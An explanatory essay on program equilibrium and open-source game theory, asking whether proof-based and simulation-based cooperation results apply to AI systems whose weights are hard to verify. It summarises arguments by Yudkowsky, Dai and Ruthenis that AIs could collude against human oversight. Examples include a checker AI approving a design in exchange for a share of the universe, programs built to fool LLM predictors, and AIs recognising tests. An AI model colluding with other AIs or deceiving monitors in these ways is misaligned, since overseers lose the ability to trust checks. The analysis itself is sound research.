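# Do models of agents that read each other's source code apply to real AI systems?

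## What the source-code-reading models assume, and what was inferred from them about AI

Open-source game theory studies games whose players are computer programs that can read one another's source code. Its best-known result concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players would both gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to. Ordinary players who meet only once defect, but programs that read each other's code can cooperate in a single game, without a contract or a reputation at stake. Some writers on AI risk expect advanced AI systems to come to trust each other in much the same way, and so to cooperate among themselves in ways that humans cannot join. How far the result supports that expectation depends on what the models assume.

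### The game and the program game

Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice first. The table gives a player's own payoff.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2 | −1 |
| **Player defects** | 3 | 0 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 3. So both defect and get 0, although each would have gotten 2 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

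In a program game, each player submits a program, which receives the other player's source code and then chooses a move. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named the matching solution concept "program equilibrium" in 2004. It is a set of programs such that no player gains by replacing their own while the others stay fixed. The payoffs are the same as in the ordinary game, but a player's choice of program can now affect the other player's move, because the other program reads it.

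### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest program to exploit this cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described such a program in the 1980s, before Tennenholtz.

If both players submit it, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, even one that differs by a single character, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets 0 at best. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

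Cooperating only with exact copies of oneself is also very fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two such programs defect on each other if one has an added comment, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. They also defect if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. A programmer could supply a list of acceptable opponents, but Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that all the reasoning about whom to trust then happens outside the program. Running the opponent's code to see what it does fails if both programs try it, because each simulation starts another and neither program ever moves.

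### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that responds to what its opponent does and ignores how the opponent's code is written. Their answer, which they called FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the version with a limit on proof length DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". In outline:

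```
DUPOC(k), on receiving the opponent's source code:
    for each text of at most k characters:
        if the text is a valid proof that
           the opponent cooperates with DUPOC(k):
               cooperate, and stop
    defect
```

A proof here is a string of symbols in a formal system that can describe what any program computes, such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Checking whether a given string is a valid proof is mechanical. If the limit k is 10 characters, DUPOC defects even against a program that always cooperates, because no proof about any program is that short. A billion characters (around 200,000 pages) should be more than enough for an opponent that simple.

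No opponent can exploit DUPOC, because DUPOC cooperates only after it has found a proof that the opponent cooperates. If the proof system is sound, so that whatever it proves is true, then the opponent does cooperate. DUPOC therefore never receives the payoff of −1, whatever the value of k.

The outcome is much harder to predict when two DUPOCs meet. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither is instructed to go first, so it seems that both searches must end without a proof and both programs must defect. Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, over several presentations with about five minutes for small-group discussion, and about 95% guessed defection.

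They were wrong, because two DUPOCs cooperate when k is large enough. Vladimir Slepnev first proved the version of this result for programs with no limit on proof length, in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues reproduce his proof. It relies on Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic which states that if a formal system proves "if P is provable, then P", then it also proves P.

Let P be the sentence "both DUPOCs cooperate". If P had a proof, each program would find in it a proof that the other cooperates, and would therefore cooperate, making P true. The formal system can derive this from the code, so it proves "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem, it then also proves P. The programs find this proof and cooperate.

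This can look like a trick, so it is worth seeing where the proof of P comes from.

1. Construct a sentence S equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". A standard technique in logic yields sentences that refer to their own provability in this way.
2. Suppose S is provable. Then the system can also prove that S is provable. Combining those two facts, it can prove P.
3. If P is provable, the DUPOCs find the proof and cooperate, so P is true. Steps 2 and 3 together give: if S is provable, then P.
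4. But that is exactly what S states. The system has therefore proved S, which makes S provable, and P follows.

Neither program acts on an unproven assumption about the other. The self-reference in S replaces the endless chain of "A proves that B proves that A proves" with a single finite argument.

Löb's theorem, however, concerns proofs of any length, and a program that has to move eventually can examine only finitely many. Critch published a length-limited version in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. Write p(k) for "two DUPOCs with limit k cooperate". Suppose the system proves, for every k above some threshold, that a proof of p(k) in at most k characters would make p(k) true. Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold, perhaps a larger one. The proof also fits inside the limit, because the general argument has a fixed length and applying it to a particular k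 adds roughly the number of characters needed to write k, which grows only with the logarithm of k.

Two copies of DUPOC cooperate, though mutual defection looks equally self-consistent, because DUPOC acts on a proof of cooperation and defects only if it finds none. Critch and colleagues also examine the reverse design, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. By the same theorem, two copies of this program defect on each other, even though it sounds more generous than DUPOC.

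Two DUPOCs also form a program equilibrium. A player who replaces one of them can get 2 by submitting a program that provably cooperates, and otherwise gets 0 or −1. The player can never get 3, because DUPOC does not cooperate with defectors. Two DUPOCs still cooperate if one contains a stray comment or is written in a different programming language. The model is still in use, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives the same equilibrium in an appendix, under the name FairBot.

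### What the result needs

DUPOC must work out, with the effort it has available, what its opponent will do. An opponent that is willing to cooperate gains nothing from this if the proof is too long. Critch and colleagues state that DUPOC does not reward opponents made of "spaghetti code" that it cannot analyse efficiently. Proof search can require an extremely large amount of computation, and Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding such questions about every program.

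The opponent's code also has to be legible, meaning that a reader can see from the text how the program chooses its move. Critch describes access to one another's source code as an extreme scenario for two humans "but trivial for computer systems". That is fair for a handwritten program, but much less clear for a neural network, whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, a very long list of learned numbers. One computer can easily send the weights to another, but the recipient may learn little from them about how the network chooses its move.

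Finally, the code shown must be the code that acts, both now and later. In the formal papers, this is true by definition. In Critch and colleagues' notation, every program carries a valid copy of its own source, and the outcome of the game is whatever the programs return when given those copies, so nobody can display one program and run another. The game also ends after one move, so nobody can edit a program after the other side has approved it. Two real parties would need some proof of which code is deployed.

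Some of the apparent rigidity is harmless, because the opponent can be somewhat unpredictable as long as there is a proof about how unpredictable it is. Critch and colleagues give a variant that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. Two such agents will both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or at least 90% when q is 0.95.

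Critch and colleagues also ask whether the theorems would apply to systems that form beliefs in other ways, such as through machine learning. They say the reasoner needs a language that can express numbers and computable functions, a way of deriving beliefs from other beliefs, and the ability to represent those derivations and the resources they require. They argue that these are features of general intelligence, so there is "some reason to expect" the results to extend to highly general reasoners. But these requirements concern only the agent doing the reading, and a reader's capability doesn't guarantee that what it reads is legible or genuine.

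### From the theorems to AI systems

The best-known statement of the inference is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. One proposed safeguard is to set AI systems with different goals against each other, for instance by having one check another's work. Yudkowsky replies that such schemes stop working once the systems can coordinate by "reasoning about (probability distributions over) each others' code". In Yudkowsky's example, one AI designs a nanosystem and another, with very different aims, inspects the design. The designer commits to share half the universe with any checker that approves the design, and the checker verifies the commitment and approves. Yudkowsky argues that humans cannot take part because they cannot reason reliably about the code of a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person). With twenty superintelligences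 plus humanity, Yudkowsky thinks the natural equilibrium is for the twenty to cooperate with one another and not with humans.

This is DUPOC's situation on a larger scale, and it has the same requirements. The checker must be able to work out what the designer will do from code it can understand, and the commitment it verifies must still bind the designer after the humans are gone. Yudkowsky's parenthesis about probability distributions relaxes the requirement for exact code, but he does not say how much uncertainty would make the argument fail. For readers who dislike the decision theory, he offers a simpler version in which the designer hides in its blueprint the code for a new superintelligence that will visibly divide the universe between the two. The checker then no longer has to work out what the designer will do, but it still has to read the new system's code.

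Dai reached a similar conclusion with less reliance on code. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) compares two AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. The companies can trade, and spend money on bargaining and contract enforcement, or they can merge, and lose money to managers who pursue their own interests. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, since they could create a third AI to act for both. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (Dai, 2019) develops the idea that AIs could combine their utility functions, the numerical rankings of outcomes that they try to maximise, and so coordinate with fewer resources and at greater scale than humans. AIs would then not need human laws to keep the peace among themselves. An AI built to let humans shut it down might also be unable to merge with one that is not, which would put it at a competitive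 disadvantage.

The argument in Dai's 2019 post does not depend on code reading, but each party to a merger would want to verify that the other has contributed its real utility function and that the joint successor will pursue the agreed mixture. Inspection is the obvious way to check. Paulson (2023), in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, doubts both the merging and the inspection, because AIs may have no explicit utility functions to merge, and reading each other's code may help them no more than studying each other's MRI scans helps humans.

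In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) replies to Yudkowsky, one of his five co-authors on the 2014 FairBot paper. Christiano expects reasoning about code to be unimportant for *early* cooperation between AIs, because the systems will probably be messy. They will have to learn about each other as humans would, by watching behaviour and using the same kinds of tools. This leaves the long run open, and both sides offer only judgements about what future systems will be like. Christiano adds that sensible checks and balances need not depend on what the AIs have an incentive to do. Developers can use gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, to select for systems that raise compelling objections to each other's proposals.

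Even if every assumption held, the theorems would establish only that programs of the right design can cooperate, not that anyone will submit them. Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, since a player who replaces one of them gets 0 at best. Critch and colleagues suspect that DUPOCs could push a whole population towards rewarding legible cooperation, but they list the conditions for this as an open problem.

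None of this shows that misaligned AIs, those with goals their makers did not intend, would fail to ally against humans. Ruthenis (2023), in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, calls the code-inspection argument plausible but "totally unnecessary". Powerful parties that hate each other often cooperate against weaker ones, and Ruthenis attributes this to communication. A tribe trying to play two colonial powers off against each other is at a disadvantage because the powers share a history and meet constantly, while the tribe meets each of them only occasionally and half understands what it hears. The powers soon discuss any offer the tribe makes to one of them, and the other can make a better one. AIs that communicate with each other faster and more precisely than they do with humans would have the same advantage, without having to prove anything about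 their source code.

This is an argument from analogy, and history also includes alliances between strong and weak powers against a common rival. A commenter on the post makes roughly that point, suggesting that AIs partly aligned with humans might form a coalition around them. Better communication also helps parties reach a bargain but doesn't give them a reason to keep it. Colonial powers had a reason because they would be dealing with each other for decades, which the one-shot game deliberately leaves out. So AIs could well form an alliance even if the program-game model doesn't apply to them, but like other alliances, it would be open to suspicion and betrayal. In the model, strangers who meet once can cooperate without being cheated only if they can read each other's code and that code is what actually runs.

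## Whether one program can work out what another will do

DUPOC has to establish that its opponent will cooperate with it. A famous theorem in computer science rules out any general method for answering questions of this kind. The idea can still work, but every way around the theorem has a drawback, usually that it takes a great deal of computation.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem concerns a program's behaviour, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. If some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. An algorithm can easily check, for example, whether a program contains the word "cooperate" or is longer than a page.

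Cooperating with DUPOC is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others don't, so the theorem applies. To prove this case directly, let M be any program, and let P be a program that ignores its opponent's code, runs M, and cooperates once M has finished. P cooperates if M halts, and otherwise never makes a move. A general method for deciding whether programs cooperate would therefore decide whether any given M halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that for every program, because a programmer could write a program that applies the method to its own code and then does the opposite of what the method predicts.

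Programs like P can look ordinary. For example, M could search for a counterexample to a conjecture about whole numbers, and predicting P's move would then require settling the conjecture.

DUPOC avoids this problem by defecting whenever it finds no proof that the other program cooperates, so it never has to decide the question. If M halts after a thousand steps, writing out those steps proves that P cooperates, and DUPOC finds this proof if its limit k is large enough. If M halts only after 10^100 steps and there is no shorter proof, the proof is too long for DUPOC to find, and it defects even though P would have cooperated. Because of the theorem, DUPOC misses some chances to cooperate, but it doesn't become exploitable.

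The theorem also doesn't cover programs that must move within a fixed number of steps. One can learn what such a program does by running it until it moves or its time is up. *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), an interview with a researcher who works on these games, describes a real tournament that disqualified any program that ran for too long. But a program with its own time limit may be unable to run its opponent to the end. If both programs have a limit of a million steps, neither can run the other for a million steps and still act on the result.

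Finally, Rice's theorem is about methods that must work on every program, however complicated. A designer who wants DUPOC to cooperate has good reason to submit a simpler program, perhaps with a proof attached. But designers can do this only if they can choose how their program works, and people who train neural networks have much less of that choice.

### What a proof search costs

Critch and colleagues have DUPOC go through all possible texts in alphabetical order and check whether each is a proof. This keeps the mathematics simple but would take far too long in practice. If the proof language has 30 symbols and a computer can check a billion texts per second, checking every text of 10 characters takes about a week, and checking every text of 20 characters takes about 11 trillion years. Each further character multiplies the time by 30, and real proofs about programs are far longer than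 20 characters.

Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order in which the programs examine the texts. If both programs start with the proof that two DUPOCs cooperate, they cooperate in a fraction of a second. More realistically, they could use heuristics to concentrate on promising lines of argument, as existing proof software does.

This answers the objection about alphabetical order, but the designers still have to know roughly which proof their programs will need, and Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between fast verification and tolerance for different implementations. Heuristics also help only when a proof exists. Against a defector, DUPOC as defined has to rule out every text up to its limit. A practical version would give up after, say, an hour. Nobody could exploit it, since it would still cooperate only after finding a proof, but two such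 programs would cooperate only if both found the right proof within the hour.

Critch and colleagues conjecture that two copies of DUPOC, written with a heuristic search, could run on an ordinary computer and finish by cooperating. They list writing and testing such a program as an open problem. They also mention an existing program that works out the results of tournaments between dozens of proof-based agents, but it uses abstract logic and assumes that the agents have unlimited time to search.

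### Proving the outcome without running the programs

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also avoids running the searches, which it describes as finite but computationally impractical. It proves what programs with limited searches would do, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code, which took about two months. Lean accepts only valid proofs, so readers don't have to trust the agents, but they do have to check that ten basic definitions match the concepts they are meant to capture.

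About 96,000 of the lines serve only to establish that if a statement has a short proof, the system can also prove, with a reasonable amount of work, that such a proof exists. Critch and colleagues had assumed a stronger version of this.

The formalisation also shows that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection, so it is DUPOC with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. In the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues use, swapping the two words throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs' searches therefore succeed or fail together, and the programs make opposite moves. DUPOC must be the one that defects, because no opponent can exploit it. Critch and colleagues had conjectured this outcome but could not prove it.

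They had also made a mistake in an exercise they marked as easy. The exercise asks about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". They answered that it cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues show that, with a large enough limit, it defects against everyone. A proof that the program defects would also prove the "if" sentence, because a conditional with a false premise is true, and so the program would defect. By Löb's theorem, it does defect, whatever the opponent is like. If specialists can get a five-line program wrong, then reading source code by eye is not a reliable way to predict how such programs will behave.

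Duclaux and colleagues report progress on four of the open problems in Critch and colleagues' list, but not on the problem of running DUPOC. Their theorem that two DUPOCs cooperate holds for every k above some threshold, but the proof doesn't establish how large that threshold is, so a designer who wanted to build DUPOC would still not know what limit to give it.

### Proving that a search has failed

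Twelve programs make 78 pairings, counting each program against itself, and the formalisation decides 69 of them. The other nine are all difficult for the same reason, which is that a program sometimes cooperates because its own search for a proof failed. To predict this, DUPOC has to prove that the other program's search fails, and such a proof can be longer than anything the search examined.

A program can be written so that no short proof shows what it will do. Such a program searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that it will defect. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof system would have proved something false. The program therefore defects, but any proof that it does must be longer than k characters.

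The problem also arises with friendlier opponents. CupodTrollBot cooperates with every program except CUPOD. It searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent is CUPOD. If it finds one, it defects; otherwise, it cooperates. DUPOC is not CUPOD, so CupodTrollBot finds no proof and cooperates with it.

A person can see this in a few seconds, but only by relying on the proof system never proving anything false. Gödel showed that such a system cannot prove in general that it is free of contradictions. For any particular n, it can prove that no proof of at most n characters ends in a contradiction. But nobody knows whether about n characters are enough for that proof, and DUPOC only checks proofs of up to k characters. If a proof that the other program cooperates fits within that limit, both programs cooperate. Otherwise, DUPOC defects against a program that is cooperating with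 it.

Giving DUPOC a sufficiently larger limit than its opponent's would remove the problem in any particular case, but two programs reading each other can't both have the larger limit.

### Running the opponent

A program can also simulate its opponent instead of relying on proofs, but two programs that always simulate each other never finish. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) solves this with a program that uses randomness. With a small probability e, the program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates how its opponent would play against it and copies that move.

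When two copies meet, each run starts another with probability 1 − e, so the average chain contains 1/e runs, or 100 if e is 0.01. The last program in the chain cooperates without simulating its opponent, and each earlier one copies the move of the program after it, so both players cooperate. Unlike DUPOC, this program can be exploited, but only slightly. With the payoffs used earlier and e at 0.01, an opponent that always defects gets 3 one time in a hundred, an average of 0.03, but could get 2 by cooperating. The simulating program loses an average of 0.01 against that opponent.

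Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that simulation works even on programs that nobody can analyse, such as large neural networks. But the players have to run each other's entire programs, perhaps a hundred times in all, to make one move. Critch and colleagues argue that a proof search guided by a good hypothesis could take less computation, because that one hypothesis can replace the whole chain of simulations.

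With three players, the obvious form of this method can run forever, because each program has two others to simulate. If e is 0.1, the first program starts an average of 1.8 simulations, these start an average of 3.24 more, and the tenth level has an average of about 357. Cooper and colleagues show that the expected running time is infinite whenever e is 0.5 or less. If e is below 0.5, the chance that the process finishes at all is at most e/(1 − e). For e = 0.1, this chance is at most one in nine, and otherwise the programs never choose a move.

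Their solution is to give all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program uses the list to determine how many levels deep to simulate, and passes a shortened list to the programs it simulates so that they stop sooner. This guarantees that the simulations end, but there are still far too many of them. Most are duplicates, so if the programs store their results, the expected amount of computation grows only as a polynomial in 1/e. Without a shared list, programs that rely purely on simulation cannot sustain some of the cooperative outcomes that exact-copy programs can.

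Cooper and colleagues want their programs to be able to punish any player whose move depends on *private* random numbers, but by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide in general whether a move does. So the programs check whether the other program reads the private numbers. This check is easy to carry out, but it also flags innocent programs that read the numbers and then ignore them.

### Predictions by language models

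Language models can read a program and predict what it will do without running it or proving anything about it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured how often these predictions are right. Their benchmark, SPARC, consists of 239 programs that people wrote for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model reads each program's code and predicts whether the program will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran the programs to get the correct answers.

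The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was correct on 87.6% of the original programs. It scored 88.0% when the programs' class names were uninformative and 84.2% when a tool had scrambled almost every name in the code, so it was not relying only on the names. Models did worse on programs that make random choices. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But the task is easier than DUPOC's, because the opponent always cooperates and reads no code, so the model doesn't have to reason about two programs that are predicting each other.

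Suppose a program cooperates whenever a language model predicts that its opponent will, and the model is right 88% of the time for both cooperators and defectors. With the same payoffs as before, a player who submits a cooperating program against it gets 2 in 88% of cases and −1 in the rest, an average of 1.64. A player who submits a typical defecting program gets 3 in 12% of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.36. Cooperating is therefore much better than defecting here, and it would be better at any accuracy above two thirds.

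But a player who wants to cheat will look for a defecting program that the language model gets wrong, rather than submit a typical one. If the model is publicly available, the player can test programs on it in private before choosing. If each attempt has an independent 12% chance of fooling the model, 20 attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success. Cheating scores higher than cooperating once the chosen program fools the model more than about 55% of the time. So 88% accuracy is useful against programs that weren't written to deceive the model, but worth very little against those that were. The scrambled names in SPARC don't test for deliberate deception, because they leave the program's logic unchanged. A valid proof of cooperation, by contrast, holds whatever the program's author intended.

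In Filan's interview, Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponents' code. As Oesterheld remembers it, the winning program contained those words but defected anyway.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of a language model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Over ten rounds of rewriting, each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing its own next one. They told some agents to cooperate without deceiving anyone, some simply to maximise their score, and some to deceive where it helped, including in how they presented their code. Only the last group wrote feints (programs designed mainly to mislead) with any frequency, according to a second language model used as a judge.

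The deceivers did not do much better than their opponents. The programs examined each other's code most in the first round and later relied more on how the opponent had played. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, often variants of tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Even so, when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the payoffs to model how a population of these agents would evolve in the Prisoner's Dilemma, deception could persist as well as cooperation. The set-up also put deceivers at a disadvantage, because an agent that fell for a trick could see what had happened and rewrite its program for the next round, which it could not do in a one-shot game.

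## What the weights of a neural network reveal to a reader

Paulson compares AIs reading each other's code to humans studying each other's MRI scans. The objection is that someone can have a complete record of a system and still not understand it. Marcellino argues in a short LessWrong post that the "source code" of a superintelligence will probably be a neural network, and that it is not at all clear that proving statements about one is computationally feasible. Someone replied that superintelligences deep into an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, may no longer be neural networks. That could be right, since a system able to redesign itself might choose a design that potential partners can check. But the reply concerns a later stage than Christiano's doubt about early cooperation, and it doesn't make today's systems easier to read.

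### Exact numbers without a stated rule

Anyone who has a network's weights and architecture can calculate its output for any input. In that sense, a network is as open as a handwritten program, but the rule it follows isn't written out in the weights.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a tiny network whose output always equals its input. It has two hidden ReLU nodes, a common type that outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise. One way to build such a network is to feed x to one node and −x to the other, then subtract the second result from the first. An input of 5 gives 5 − 0 = 5, and −5 gives 0 − 5 = −5. The weights are 1, −1, 1 and −1. No single weight shows that the network copies its input, and a reader finds the rule only by working through the positive and negative cases. Each extra ReLU node can double the number of cases, so a network with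 300 of them could have up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

This also undermines the argument that made two DUPOCs cooperate. Löb's theorem needs the premise that if there is a proof that both players cooperate, then they do. For DUPOC, the premise follows from the code. Suppose a network has learned to act like DUPOC by cooperating when it sees a convincing proof that its opponent will. It may really have this disposition, but nobody can tell from the weights. Deriving the premise would require proving that the network finds and accepts a proof whenever a short enough one exists. That may not be true, because a network doesn't go through every text in order and can misjudge a long argument.

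Without the premise, Löb's theorem doesn't guarantee that two such networks will cooperate, though they still might. They also lose DUPOC's protection against exploitation, because a network can accept a flawed proof.

### One run and every run

A language model performs a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token (a word or part of a word), so a limit on the number of tokens also limits the total computation. Rice's theorem therefore does not prevent DUPOC from proving that a network cooperates with it. In principle, DUPOC could do so by writing out the whole calculation. A network with a trillion weights that produces 10,000 tokens of reasoning performs about 2 × 10^16 operations. A proof that recorded each one would be at least 20 million times as long as the billion characters that seemed generous for a simple program.

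Running the network on an input takes much less work than writing out a proof, but it shows how the network behaves only on that exact input. In any longer interaction, the network will face inputs that nobody can list in advance.

A reader would like to know how the network behaves on *all* inputs of some kind. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. A checker who sees only the outputs may have to try them all, unless the relevant texts have a compact description, such as a simple grammar.

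A checker with the weights can do better by reasoning about many inputs at once. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of 45 experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 ReLU nodes, whereas earlier dedicated tools had handled perhaps 10 to 20 hidden nodes. One of the proven properties is that a network always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away. But Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

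Newer tools save work by starting with a range for each input and calculating, layer by layer, a range that must contain each node's value. These ranges are always valid but often too wide to be useful. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x and y, that each lie between −1 and 1. Their sum and their difference both lie between −2 and 2. Adding the sum to the difference gives 2x, which also lies between −2 and 2, but a tool that treats the sum and the difference as unrelated can only calculate a range of −4 to 4.

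This slack grows with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used the simple ranges in parts of small digit-recognition networks, the final bounds differed from those of a more careful method by about 4 to 6 in one network and by 750 or more in a deeper one. If the ranges are too wide, the tool must split the problem into smaller pieces, and in the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially.

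Developers of these tools compete every year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), lists test networks with up to 138 million parameters, the largest being an image classifier. A large language model can have more than a thousand times as many. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are much harder to verify. The two in the benchmark devoted to them had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because the team that proposed them deliberately made them small. Participants and other teams chose which networks to propose as tests, so these sizes don't show how large a network the tools can verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), summarises the 2026 competition, which again compared tools on scalability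 and speed.

Faster tools would not solve the whole problem. A typical task is to prove that an image classifier gives the same answer when every pixel changes by at most a small amount, and those changes are easy to write as a range for each input number. Nobody knows how to write "cooperates with anyone who would cooperate in return" as ranges of input numbers.

### Shorter proofs from understanding

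If someone understands how a network works, they may be able to prove things about it with less computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 small transformers they trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could run them all, and the networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

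By examining the weights, Gross and colleagues worked out the method. The networks pay more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copy the number that gets the most attention. Gross and colleagues used this explanation to design proofs that guarantee a minimum accuracy. They tried 102 strategies, including these:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
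|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Analyse the network's main parts separately | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Rely on more of the explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The 95.3% proof takes about four million times less computation than running the network on every input. It checks only inputs with at most three different numbers, because a network of this kind that is right on the relevant simpler inputs must also be right on the more complicated ones.

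The proofs that take the least computation to check guarantee less because the explanation they rely on is only approximately true. It leaves small errors, and a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of them. When Gross and colleagues approximated several parts of the attention calculation separately, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. That would be a serious problem for large networks, which have many layers, whereas the networks they studied had only one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later papers on the method, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025), and recommends compact proofs as a way to judge how accurate and simple an explanation is.

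Even a 95.3% guarantee would be weak protection against an opponent, because it is an average over all inputs and leaves almost 800,000 on which the network might be wrong. Only one input matters in a one-shot game, and a player who wanted to cheat would make the network defect on that input.

### What interpretability offers short of proof

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computation, and it could still help a reader who doesn't need a proof. Duclaux and colleagues expect interpretability tools to help identify the aspects of a model's computation that let other agents reason about the model's behaviour and respond to it.

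The explanations may well be incomplete. Gross and colleagues found no computationally efficient way to check the copying step even in their one-layer networks, apparently in part because they didn't understand how the weights carry it out. In a large model, a reader could know what many of the parts do and still not know how they combine to produce a decision to cooperate or defect.

An opponent with good interpretability tools might learn, for instance, that a network shows none of the usual internal signs of deception when it promises to cooperate. This is a good reason to trust the promise more, but it doesn't prove the promise is sincere. The tools may miss an unusual form of deception, and a developer could train the network until the tools find no signs of it.

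### When partial evidence is worth nothing

Duclaux and colleagues model programs that get evidence about each other instead of code. Each program receives a belief, a list of probabilities for the programs its opponent might have submitted. The opponent's actual program determines this belief, but different programs may produce the same one. If the belief always identifies the opponent's program with certainty, the model is the usual program game. If every program produces the same belief, no choice of program can affect the other player's move, and the game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

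In between, the result depends on whether cheating changes what the opponent sees. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has "undetectable deviations" if, for any program the player planned to submit and any belief it receives, there is a substitute that looks the same to the opponent and makes whatever move the player likes. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the only pure equilibrium outcomes (those without randomised choices) are those of the ordinary game.

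To prove this, suppose two programs are in equilibrium, but one player's move is not a best reply to the other's. That player can switch to a lookalike program that does make a best reply. The opponent's program receives the same belief as before, so it makes the same move, and the player who switched gains. This contradicts the assumption that the programs were in equilibrium, so in any equilibrium the moves must be best replies to each other, which makes them a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game. Conversely, players can reproduce any Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game by submitting programs that ignore their input and make the equilibrium moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium outcome is therefore mutual defection.

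Duclaux and colleagues give black-box testing as an example. If a player can only run the opponent's program on a set of test inputs, the opponent can submit a program that behaves well on those inputs and defects on others. Testing deters this only if the program can't distinguish a test from the real interaction. AI systems that recognise when they are being tested are therefore a problem for other AIs as well as for humans.

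Any change to a network's behaviour changes its weights, but publishing the weights may not let a reader with limited computing power detect the change. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that hidden behaviour in a network can be computationally infeasible to find, even for a reader who has every weight.

### How much evidence is enough

The theorem doesn't cover readers who can catch some cheats but not others. To study such readers, Duclaux and colleagues ran an experiment with versions of eight simple programs: DUPOC, CUPOD, one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and four that simulate their opponent against fixed test programs.

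Transparency here is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits, so a transparency of 0.48 means the signal provides an average of 1.44 bits. Programs that act alike tend to be hard to distinguish by behavioural signals, and programs with similar code by syntactic signals. Each program also has a level of caution. At a level of 0.8, it cooperates only if it assigns a probability of at least 80% to the opponent being one it would cooperate with.

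The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
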